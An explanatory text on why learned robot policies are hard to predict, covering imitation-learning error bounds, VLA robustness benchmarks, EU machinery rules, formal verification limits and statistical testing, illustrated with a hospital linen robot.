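A porter can read a rule such as "keep to the right" once and rely on it, but rules for handling cloth are much harder to write. Suppose the hospital fits an arm to the linen robot so that it can put folded sheets on the shelves of each ward. Every sheet sags a little differently, so a programmer would struggle to specify in advance where the fingers should close. For such tasks, engineers often train a policy on recordings of people doing the job, usually by remote control.

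### What the designers still choose

The designers first choose a family of possible policies, typically a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. They collect demonstrations, which pair what the robot sensed, x, with the action u that the person chose. They also choose an objective, such as making the average squared error

L(θ) = E[(π_θ(x) − u)²]

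as small as possible. A computer then adjusts θ little by little until the error stops falling.

Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) describe NEO-VLA, a recent policy of this kind, in *From Pixels to Actions*. They trained it on 2.2 million recorded episodes from nine public collections. Simulated recordings made up 42% of the stored data but only 15% of the training examples. The researchers also weighted errors in moving the gripper twice as heavily as errors in moving the joints or the body.

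Although anyone can read these decisions, they are not enough to work out what the robot will do when a sheet slips. That depends on parameters that the computer found during training. The main network alone has 2 billion of them, and reading them all would not show what the robot will do either.

Even a sensible decision about the data can have surprising effects. Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, found that some recordings began with the robot standing still because the operator or the software had been slow to start. Policies trained on these recordings had trouble starting to move. When the team removed the still frames, policies trained on a single task improved in simulation, but a policy trained on many tasks got worse and more often began a task nobody had asked for.

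### From pictures and words to movements

NEO-VLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. If it controlled the linen robot's arm, the instruction might be "put the sheets on the top shelf".

1. The program divides each camera image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and turns each square into a list of numbers, called a token. It uses up to three cameras, with one image from the present and one from a moment earlier, and at most 88 of these tokens per image.
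2. It turns the instruction into tokens too, and adds others for the type of robot and the measured positions of its joints.
3. The tokens pass through a network of 40 layers. In each layer, tokens take in information from one another, so the token for "shelf" can draw on the squares that show one.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers arranged as a plan of movement 30 time steps long. Using the results from the larger network's layers, it turns the random numbers into a usable plan in ten rounds.
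5. The program converts the plan into the robot's own units, such as centimetres of gripper movement per step, and the robot carries it out.

The fourth step relies on a simple piece of mathematics. During training, the computer mixes a demonstrated plan a with random noise z:

a_τ = (1 − τ)z + τa.

As τ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure noise to the demonstrated plan. The action expert learns to estimate the direction of this change, a − z, from the mixture, the images and the instruction. A working robot has no demonstrated plan, so the program starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps in the estimated direction, each covering a tenth of the way.

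The same images and instruction can therefore lead to different movements. If some demonstrators reached around the left of a lamp and others around the right, the noise may determine which way the arm goes. An exact prediction requires the random numbers as well as x. Engineers can fix these numbers to repeat a run, but the Toyota team notes that policies running on graphics processors may still not repeat exactly.

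These policies also plan and carry out several steps of movement at a time. The Toyota team's model plans 16 steps and carries out eight before it plans again. At ten steps a second, if a nurse reaches for the shelf just after a new plan begins, the policy may not adjust its output in response for 0.8 seconds.

### One mistake leads to another

A policy that copies people correctly 99% of the time in the situations they recorded can make mistakes much more than 1% of the time when it controls the robot, because each action affects what the robot senses next. Suppose the people who demonstrated the task always kept the gripper level. If the policy tilts it slightly, the next images will be unlike any in the recordings. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which may tilt the gripper further.

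Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reached, and let T be the number of steps. Each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (completely wrong). If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the demonstrator's, then

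J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT².

The T is squared because a longer task has more steps where a first mistake can happen and more steps that can go wrong after that mistake.

If ε = 0.01 and T = 100 (ten seconds of movement at ten steps a second), then εT² = 100. The total cost of 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so the bound does not rule out failure at every step.

That is an upper limit, and most policies will do better. Suppose a policy runs for 100 steps, has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, and never recovers from one. About 63% of its runs will go wrong, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, and the average run will lose 37 steps. Over ten steps, the same policy would lose about half a step on average, so making the task ten times longer multiplies the loss by about 70. A policy that always recovered at once would lose an average of one step in a hundred, however long the task.

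Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), teaches the policy to recover. The engineers let the trained policy control the robot while an expert indicates what he or she would do in each situation it reaches. They add these corrections to the data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. The data then include tilted grippers and the movements that level them. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods.

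With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uεT, plus an amount that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert could correct any mistake within five steps, u would be at most 5, and uεT would be at most 5 × 0.01 × 100 = 5. Doubling the task's length would double this to 10 but quadruple εT².

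The improvement depends on u being small. An expert can level a tilted gripper but cannot restore a smashed glass, so in the second case u could be almost as large as T, and the cost could still grow with the square of T. Keeping ε at 0.01 may also be hard, because the policy now has to handle a wider range of situations.

The designers therefore can't use ε alone to work out how often the robot will drop the sheets. They also need to know how well it recovers, which they can find out by running the whole task many times.

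### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose the designers train the arm's policy twice on the same recordings, changing only the parameters' random starting values. In every recording, the linen shelf stands to the left of a window. One policy might learn to find the shelf by its edges and the other by the window. Both would pass tests in that ward while the shelf stayed in place, but the policy that relies on the window would fail if somebody moved the shelf.

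In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets all the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor guide to its score on the pixelated one.

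A larger network that had learned from far more images did better, averaging 55.5% on the pixelated photographs. Its standard deviation on them was 0.8 points, still several times that on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in networks trained to detect eye disease in retinal photographs. The performance of ten copies varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

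These were image classifiers from 2020, but robot policies are trained in a similar way. The Toyota team acknowledges that its statistics describe only the policies it tested and leave out the variation between training runs, which would have been very expensive to measure. A manufacturer that retrains its robot's policy therefore has to test it again, even if the data and method have barely changed.

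### When somebody moves the camera

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, for example putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many vision-language-action models succeed on more than 90% of these tasks. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for barely visible changes in where the objects start.

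In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the average fall in success rate across all ten, in percentage points, and the success rates of two, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. OpenVLA-OFT uses a camera on the robot's wrist as well as one watching the scene. π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence.

| What changed | Average fall, ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
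|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Position or angle of the scene camera | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Blur and other image noise | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Layout of objects | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background textures | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Moving the camera and changing the starting pose lowered success rates by far the most. Both changes would be easy to overlook in a hospital, where a bed might knock the robot's camera a few degrees out of line. The wrist camera helped. When the scene camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT in the table, which has a wrist camera, succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with only 16.8% for a version without one.

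The averages understate the effect of layout, because the layout category includes scenes in which the researchers only added extra objects. Several models did well in those scenes but much worse when the object they had to pick up was moved. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested such moves separately, the success rates of π0 and another model, OpenVLA, fell to zero once the object was more than a short distance from its usual place. π0.5, a newer model from Physical Intelligence, still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks.

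The models also coped with rewording, apparently because they largely ignored the instruction. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and in one group of tasks its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. Zhou, Xu and colleagues typed "fdsgfdsgsd" as the instruction and saw nearly the same movement as with the real one. When they removed the salad dressing, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood.

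Designers would have had little reason to suspect this habit from the standard test. A linen robot that had learned this way would put sheets on the usual shelf whatever the nurse typed, and nobody would notice until a nurse wanted them somewhere else.

### Newer models and real robots

Models have improved a great deal since those tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that succeeds on 98.2% of the original LIBERO tasks and 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus variations. The policy succeeds 96.2% of the time when the robot starts in a different pose, the change that cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 37.2%, and 91.2% of the time when the instructions are reworded. But *ΔWAM* reports that its method alone does not solve changes of camera view or large rearrangements of the scene. Fan and colleagues report that NEO-VLA gains most under camera changes and image noise, possibly because the network receives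 each camera's angle as part of its input.

The gap is therefore narrower, but it remains. ΔWAM fails on 1.8% of the original tasks and 12.2% of the varied ones, nearly seven times as many. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another model, tested on the variations without extra training. That model failed on 3.25% of the original tasks and about 20% of 10,030 variations. At those rates, a hospital robot expected to drop one load of sheets in 30 would drop one in five.

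Developers have also known about the seven kinds of change since October 2025 and may have designed their models with them in mind. A good score on a published list of changes is weaker evidence of how a model will handle unlisted ones, such as a scratched lens or a worn gripper finger.

All these results come from simulations. The most careful large study on real hardware is still the Toyota team's, which tested two-armed robots on tabletop tasks ranging from moving a kiwi fruit to coring and slicing an apple. The team trained general policies, which it calls large behaviour models, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It then trained copies further on single tasks and compared them with policies trained on only one task. The team ran 1,800 real trials, in which the people running the robots did not know which policy they were testing, and more than 47,000 simulated trials.

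Success fell on most tasks when conditions changed, but broad training helped. In simulation, the broadly trained policies were clearly better than single-task policies on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of the 16 when lighting, textures and camera positions changed. They also needed much less data for each new task. When a real robot set a breakfast table, a broadly trained policy given 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

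For the real robots, the changes were new objects, extra clutter and a different robot station. The team chose changes that were easy to set up and avoided those that would have made the robot fail most of the time, because frequent failures make it hard to tell which policy is better. The results therefore do not show how badly a real robot does under the worst changes.

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, looked for the conditions in which a robot does poorly. They ran 2,331 trials of three tasks on a real robot, varying the object's position on an 11 by 11 grid, the height of the table and the position of the camera. Their method fits a statistical model to the trials so far. The model predicts the robot's score in every combination of conditions, including untested ones, and estimates how uncertain each prediction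 is. The researchers then run the trial that should teach them most. With a limit of 100 trials, this method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer than choosing trials at random. A hospital could use such a model to learn that a robot arm does well at most shelf heights but poorly at the far end of the lowest shelf.

### Robots that go on learning

The policies discussed so far stopped changing before anyone tested them. Some robots may keep learning at work, so the policy in use may differ from the one that was tested. Suppose the linen robot at first keeps 1.2 metres from people and reduces this distance by 1% after each day without a complaint. Nobody is likely to notice a change of at most 1.2 centimetres a day, but after 60 such days the robot passes people at 66 centimetres. A fixed minimum of one metre, set in a part of the program that does not learn, would have stopped the drift on the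 nineteenth day.

A manufacturer can avoid drift in its robots' behaviour by collecting data from them, training a new policy at headquarters and testing it before release. The policy then changes only with each new version. A new version can still behave unexpectedly. At Waymo, new software for predicting other vehicles' movements led its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Industry representatives asked for a delay because many technical standards were not ready, according to IBF Solutions, which advises manufacturers on machine safety. But a Northern Ireland Assembly document written after the EU amended the regulation in 2026 still gives the January date.

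The regulation requires manufacturers of self-evolving machines to ensure that the machines log their safety-related decisions and that people can still intervene (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026). If the learning part performs a safety function, the manufacturer can't self-certify the machine and needs an independent body to assess it.

The scope of "self-evolving" is less clear. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* gives the example of an industrial algorithm that continuously updates itself. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, a certification company's guide, says the independent assessment applies whenever an AI system performs a safety function. If the term covers only systems that keep changing after sale, a trained person detector that stays fixed might fall outside the rule, although its designers could not have worked out its behaviour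 from its parameters either.

Without the 2026 amendment, a robot with a learned safety system would have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how the amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act to avoid this overlap. Requirements for AI in machines will now come mainly through machinery law.

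Logging helps investigators explain an accident afterwards, and a person who can intervene may still be too slow, as the linen robot's technician would be. Of these duties, the independent assessment could improve prediction most, but the assessor sees the machine before it has learned anything in use. The assessor will find out more if the manufacturer has set fixed limits on what learning can change, such as the one-metre minimum distance.

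### Are learned policies more predictable in rates?

Someone who favours learned policies could reply that this section should have concentrated on predicting how often a robot succeeds, rather than how it will move. A hand-written program may fail completely in a situation its programmers did not plan for, whereas a policy trained on thousands of varied examples will usually do something reasonable there, even if nobody can say exactly what. The policy's individual movements may be harder to predict, but its success rate could be steadier and therefore easier to predict.

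There is good evidence that behaviour learned from data is partly predictable. In the Toyota study, the policies with the broadest training held up best under changed conditions, and their performance rose smoothly as the team added training data. Liao and colleagues could predict scores for combinations they had not tried. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a simulated benchmark of 28 tasks, reports strong correlations between its results and those of real robots, so engineers may be able to estimate some rates without thousands of physical trials.

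But the Toyota team compared learned policies with other learned policies, so its results do not show that learned policies have steadier success rates than hand-written programs. For jobs such as handling sheets, this may hardly matter, because nobody has a hand-written program that does them well. Hand-written rules do work for driving along a corridor, and designers who replaced them with a learned policy would give up a program they can read for an advantage that these studies did not measure.

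Averages can also hide odd failures. In simulation under normal conditions, one of the Toyota team's broadly trained policies turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of its runs. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. It no longer froze when the team changed the lighting, textures and camera, although a designer might expect harder conditions to make every fault worse.

The larger difficulty is that a measured rate belongs to the conditions in which engineers measured it. OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% was an accurate figure for LIBERO and a very poor guide to what would happen after somebody moved the camera. If a share q of a robot's working day passes with the camera out of line, its overall success rate is

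97.1(1 − q) + 59.7q.

If q is 10%, this gives about 93%, and if q is 50%, about 78%. The objection is therefore right where designers know which conditions the robot will meet and how often, and have tested the same policy they deliver. They can measure the two success rates in a laboratory, but to find q they would have to learn how often beds bump into the robot and how long the camera stays crooked before someone straightens it.

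## What a proof about a robot can and cannot establish

A success rate measured with a straight camera may not hold once the camera is crooked. A mathematical proof can cover every camera angle within a stated range, including angles nobody has tried. Engineers call this formal verification. They have used it to prove useful facts about many robots, although one theorem seems at first to make the effort hopeless.

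### Rice's theorem, for programs and for robots

In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine correctly, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. If one could, a programmer could write a program that uses the algorithm to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. Henry Gordon Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) extended this to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack, such as giving zero for every input. No algorithm can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

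Rice's theorem does not apply directly to robots, whose programs run indefinitely, react to their surroundings and have to respond in every cycle within a fixed time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, prove a version that does. They describe a robot's behaviour as an endless stream of interactions,

(s₀, b₀)(s₁, b₁)(s₂, b₂)…,

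where s is what the sensors report in one cycle and b is what the robot does in response, which may be nothing. A robot has a property if every stream it can produce has it. For the linen robot, the property might be that it never commands a speed above 1.5 metres per second.

The theorem covers properties that are non-trivial, meaning that some robots have them and others don't, and "regular", meaning that they meet two conditions. First, if a stream breaks the property, a period of idling beforehand must not repair it. Second, if idling for ever breaks the property, a period of activity beforehand must not repair it. The speed limit is regular because a robot that waits an hour before speeding still breaks it, and an idle robot never does. "Delivers at least one load" is not regular, because idling for ever breaks it but a single delivery beforehand repairs it.

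The proof combines an ordinary robot with an idle one. Take any program q and build a robot that stands still while it runs q in the background, a few steps per cycle. If q ever stops, the robot drives off at 3 metres per second. This robot breaks the speed limit if q stops and obeys it if q runs for ever. A method that could check the speed limit for every robot would therefore also reveal whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. (If idling itself breaks the property, the construction works the other way round. The robot behaves well until q stops and then goes idle.)

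For example, q might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying that this robot never speeds would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742.

### How much the theorem rules out

Hospitals don't need a method that works for every possible robot. If the last piece of the linen robot's software caps its speed, the proof that it stays within the limit takes one line. The same cap would keep even the Goldbach robot within it.

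Wiedermann and van Leeuwen similarly recommend design methods that make robots correct by construction. But they also conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", programs meant to stop a robot from acting unethically while it works. That conclusion goes too far if it covers every program that restrains a robot. The speed cap is a simple governor, and it works because it does not have to predict what the rest of the program will do. An ethical governor would be much harder to build, but largely because nobody can define "unethical" as exactly as a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second.

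The theorem also requires robots that can run any program, either on their own processors or with help from an outside computer. The Goldbach search needs more and more memory as the numbers grow, and no real robot has unlimited memory. A robot with a fixed memory has a finite number of internal states, so a computer could in principle examine them all. In practice there are too many to examine, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states.

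Limiting the time has a similar effect. "Never speeds during its first hour" is not a regular property, because adding an hour of idling to the start of any stream that broke it would make the stream satisfy it. A computer could in principle try everything that might happen in that hour, but a single yes-or-no sensor read ten times a second can produce 2^100 different sequences in ten seconds.

A second result does not depend on unlimited memory. It shows that no examiner, human or machine, can correctly judge certain robots, even with the robot's complete program and any finite test the examiner chooses. Suppose a robot stands still until it learns that it has passed its examination, and then speeds. Passing it is wrong because it then breaks the speed limit, and failing it is wrong because it then stands still forever.

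The proof requires the robot to learn the examiner's verdict. Keeping the verdict from it may be difficult, since a robot carrying linen around a ward can infer that it passed. But an examiner who read the program would find the instruction to speed after passing, and would fail the robot. This would be a mistake by the theorem's definitions, but a hospital would still want the robot rejected.

### Batteries and stopwatches

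Limited memory no longer guarantees an answer when the designers want to prove something about the physical world, where quantities vary continuously. A hybrid automaton is a model that combines a program's modes with such quantities. The linen robot might have a "driving" mode, in which its battery falls by 10 to 15 percentage points an hour, and a "charging" mode, in which it rises by 40 to 50. The usual question is whether the system can ever reach a certain state, such as a flat battery in a corridor.

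In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) investigated which models let a computer always answer this question. They studied rectangular automata, in which every quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits, as the battery does. Their method always gives an answer if the model never compares two quantities with different limits on their rates, and gives a quantity a new value whenever the limits on its rate change.

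Without either condition, no method works for every model, even if the models contain only ordinary clocks and one stopwatch. The proof uses the continuous quantities as a computer's memory, since a number with unlimited decimal places can store a whole number of any size. Mitra concludes in the lecture slides *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for rectangular automata as a class.

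The linen robot's battery breaks the second condition because, when the robot docks, the rate at which the charge changes is different but the charge continues from its previous level. A record of how long the robot has driven that day is a stopwatch, because it pauses while the robot waits. A designer could easily want both the charge and the driving time in the model.

As with Rice's theorem, the result applies to the whole class, but individual cases may be easy. Suppose the robot leaves its dock only with more than 20% charge, and no trip takes longer than half an hour. It uses at most 7.5 percentage points on a trip, so its charge never falls below 12.5%. This short argument covers infinitely many starting charges and rates of discharge.

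Engineers use programs called theorem provers to construct and check longer arguments of this kind. Farrell and colleagues (2018) mention that KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, has been used to verify the navigation of robotic vehicles, including both the software's decisions and the continuous movement. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) mentions a related tool and includes control algorithms for surgical robots among its examples.

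### A lift door in seven states

If a model has a manageable number of states, a computer can examine them all without human help, which is called model checking. Suppose the linen robot must never be in the lift's doorway when the door is closed, and its first design lets it enter whenever the door is open. The designers model the robot's position (lobby, doorway or lift) and the door (open or closed). In the model, only one of these changes at a time, and the lift may open or close its door at any moment.

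The model checker starts with the robot in the lobby and the door closed. It adds every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, and continues until it finds no new ones. In this model it soon reaches the forbidden state, and it prints the path that led there, which engineers call a counterexample:

1. The robot is in the lobby and the door is closed.
2. The door opens.
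3. The robot moves into the doorway.
4. The door closes on the robot.

The designers therefore add a hold signal. The robot switches it on before entering and off once it is inside, and the lift keeps its door open while the signal is on. The checker now finds these states:

| State | Robot | Door | Hold signal | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lobby | Closed | Off | 2 |
| 2 | Lobby | Open | Off | 1, 3 |
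| 3 | Lobby | Open | On | 4 |
| 4 | Doorway | Open | On | 5 |
| 5 | Lift | Open | On | 6 |
| 6 | Lift | Open | Off | 7 |
| 7 | Lift | Closed | Off | 6 |

Three positions, two door states and two signal states make 12 combinations, but only these seven can occur. The robot is in the doorway only in state 4, when the door is open. The checker has proved the property

G ¬(doorway ∧ closed),

where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The proof covers every sequence of events in the model, however long.

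The same model fails a different check, which is whether the robot eventually gets into the lift. The counterexample is a loop between states 1 and 2, in which the door can keep opening and closing before the robot switches on its signal. Engineers call the property in the earlier check safety (something bad never happens) and the property in this one liveness (something good eventually happens). Designers who checked only safety could approve a robot that stays in the lobby for ever.

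Suppose the real lift cancels any hold signal after 20 seconds, so that nobody can block it for long, and the designers don't know this. A child stops in front of the robot as it crosses the threshold. The robot brakes, the signal lapses and the door closes on the robot. The proof contains no error, but the lift in the model has no timer. If the designers add a timer to the model, the checker finds the accident as a sequence of five events: the door opens, the robot signals, the robot enters the doorway, the signal lapses and the door closes.

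### When the states multiply

Each new yes-or-no variable can double the number of states in a model. With 20 such variables, a model has up to 2^20 states, or about a million, which a computer can examine quickly. With 100 variables, it has up to about 10^30. A computer that examined a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to examine them all.

Engineers can shrink a model by treating similar states as one. If each of ten identical linen robots can be in one of five states, the fleet has 5^10 combinations, or about 9.8 million. If engineers only need to know how many robots are in each state, 1,001 combinations remain. Farrell and colleagues describe this counting method for robot swarms, but point out that researchers have applied it only to swarms whose members all behave alike. Engineers modelling a hospital with linen, pharmacy and cleaning robots would have to count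 each type separately.

Designers can also leave out variables that seem irrelevant, such as the lighting in the lift lobby. Each omission makes the search faster but adds a domain assumption. The assumption that lighting is irrelevant would be false if the lift's door sensor worked badly in bright sunlight.

### Verifying what the robot chooses

The hardest things to model are outside the robot. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) proposes avoiding much of this modelling by verifying what the robot chooses given its beliefs, rather than what then happens in the world. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "someone is in the doorway", which the perception software adds or removes. A separate part of the program, called the agent, reads the beliefs and selects goals and plans. Because the beliefs, goals and plans are explicit, a model checker can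 inspect them.

The checker does not need to simulate the hospital. It can switch the beliefs on and off in every combination and examine what the agent chooses. One property to check might be

B(someone in doorway) → ¬choose(enter),

which means that if the agent has the belief that someone is in the doorway, it does not choose to enter. With five yes-or-no beliefs, the checker has only 32 combinations to consider at each decision, whatever the visitors are doing.

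Researchers have used model checking in this way on an agent that takes the pilot's place in an unmanned aircraft. Farrell and colleagues report that the researchers verified the agent's decisions against rules and recommendations of the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. Their 2026 workshop report gives another example, the Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Groups of rules control its movement, speech and lights, and researchers checked its decision-making. The people living with it can create new behaviours, so the researchers also provided support for verifying those.

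A proof about a robot's choices stays valid when the robot moves to another building, as long as its program and its set of beliefs stay the same. After an accident, investigators can use the proof to rule out a bad choice and look for bad information instead.

The drawback is that the beliefs may be false. When the linen robot's scanner missed a patient's plastered leg, the agent would have believed the path was clear and, given that belief, correctly chosen to drive on. As the 2018 paper notes, this approach leaves the correctness of sensors and actuators for someone else to establish. It also covers only the beliefs the designers included. If the agent has no belief about people beside the cabinet, the designers cannot even state the rule that the robot must not turn into them.

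Suppose the proof shows that the agent always stops when it believes someone is ahead, but the perception software misses one person in 10,000. If the robot encounters 200 people a day in its path, it will miss one about every 50 days. The proof rules out bad choices by the agent as a cause of collisions, but the designers still have to measure how often the perception software misses people.

### Proofs about neural networks

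The perception software is usually a neural network, which engineers can also try to verify. They generally prove that small changes to the input cannot change the answer. For the linen robot, they might show that the score for "person" on a photo of a patient stays above 0.5 even if the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale.

A simple method passes ranges of values through the network. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The method repeats this for each layer, and the proof is complete if the lowest possible final score is above 0.5.

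This method can miss connections between values. Suppose a neuron subtracts one value from another, and the two are always equal and between 0 and 1. The result is always zero, but calculating with ranges only narrows it to between −1 and 1. The tool can split the input range in half and treat each half separately, which narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten rounds of halving narrow it to about ±0.001 but create 1,024 pieces. That is manageable for one input, but a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each once would create 2^3,072 pieces.

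Modern tools track more connections and choose carefully where to split. But Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. No known method solves all such problems quickly as they grow.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools and still describe the subject as "an open problem". The table shows the sizes of three of the networks that the organisers set as tasks. The tools did not necessarily succeed on networks of these sizes.

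| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two vision transformers, for small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16, for larger images | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Some of the VGGNet16 tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision-transformer task used two networks with few layers, because larger ones are hard to verify, and these networks classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. A proof that small changes to an image leave a network's answer the same does not show that the answer is right, so a network could provably keep classifying a cardboard nurse as a person.

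The main network of the robot policy NEO-VLA has 2 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than 26,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

The impossibility theorems do not rule out a tool that sometimes gives no answer, and the contest's scoring allows for one. A correct result earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and "unknown" scores zero, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. If two tools disagree, the one that claims to have found a violation must produce an input that causes it. Anyone can check that input by running the network on it. A claim that no violation exists is harder to check, and a user who relies on it is also trusting that the tool has no bugs.

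These tasks mostly treat a network in isolation. On a robot, the network's output changes what it receives next, so engineers also need proofs about the whole loop. Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools and 12 such tasks. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tools have to prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds from any starting position and speed within given ranges. The network receives five numbers, including the distance to the car ahead, and no camera images, so the proof applies only if the car measures this distance correctly. The organisers say that the tools still cannot handle very large networks and that closed loops remain a key challenge.

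### Where the model ends

Perception is hard to verify partly because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a person. Engineers therefore have no complete specification to prove, so they prove that the system's answer stays the same when particular photographs are changed slightly. Farrell and colleagues also note that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may matter much less than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. In another of their examples, a system mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A proof that the vehicle stops for pedestrians would still hold, and the vehicle would stop for the picture.

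Other learned parts raise the same difficulty. In 2024, Leahy and colleagues wrote that verifying decisions made by opaque AI components was an unsolved problem, partly because any assumptions about the distribution of the data will very likely be wrong. The 2026 workshop report finds progress in analysing networks on their own, but no general way to turn those results into guarantees about a whole system. Its roadmap places certified systems that combine learned and logical parts more than 20 years away.

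People are harder still to model. In 2018, Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher considered formal methods largely unable to verify human behaviour. Researchers can compensate by combining proofs with other evidence, as a team did with a robot that hands table legs to a person. Before the handover, the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure all have to be right. The team used formal verification, simulated tests and experiments with the physical robot, and used results from one method to correct the models and requirements for another. This worked for one narrow task, but a visitor in a hospital corridor can act in far more ways than a person taking a table leg from a robot.

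A robot's model can become out of date even if it was accurate at first. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that detect when the model no longer matches the robot's surroundings, and note that it is unclear how to verify that such a model was correct in the first place. The hardware can also differ from the model before the robot starts work. The workshop report describes a system for grasping space debris. Engineers formalised 20 requirements for it and verified the software with a program-proving tool and run-time monitors. Tests on a physical robot then showed that requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits.

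A proof therefore predicts limits on what a robot will do, provided that the world matches the proof's model of it. This can still be very useful, especially if the model is simple enough to check. The corrected proof about the lift door depends on a few facts that a technician could test in an afternoon, such as whether the lift obeys the hold signal and for how long. If the lift company later installs a new controller, the technician has to test these facts again, even though the robot has not changed.

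## What testing can and cannot establish

A technician tests the hospital lift's hold signal 50 times in an afternoon. Each time, she switches the signal on for ten seconds, and the door stays open. The signal evidently works most of the time, but a short calculation shows how often it could still fail.

Suppose the signal fails with probability p at each attempt, independently of the other attempts. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which such a run would be a 5% coincidence, set

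(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so that n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a signal works in all 50 trials, a technician can be 95% confident that it fails less than 6% of the time. Statisticians get this limit from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials.

By the same rule, showing that the linen robot bumps into someone on fewer than one trip in 10,000 would take 30,000 trips without a bump, or about two years at 40 trips a day. Even a robot ten times safer, which averages one bump in 100,000 trips, has a 26% chance of at least one bump during the test. The hospital could still complete the demonstration after one bump, but it would need about 47,000 trips in all, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

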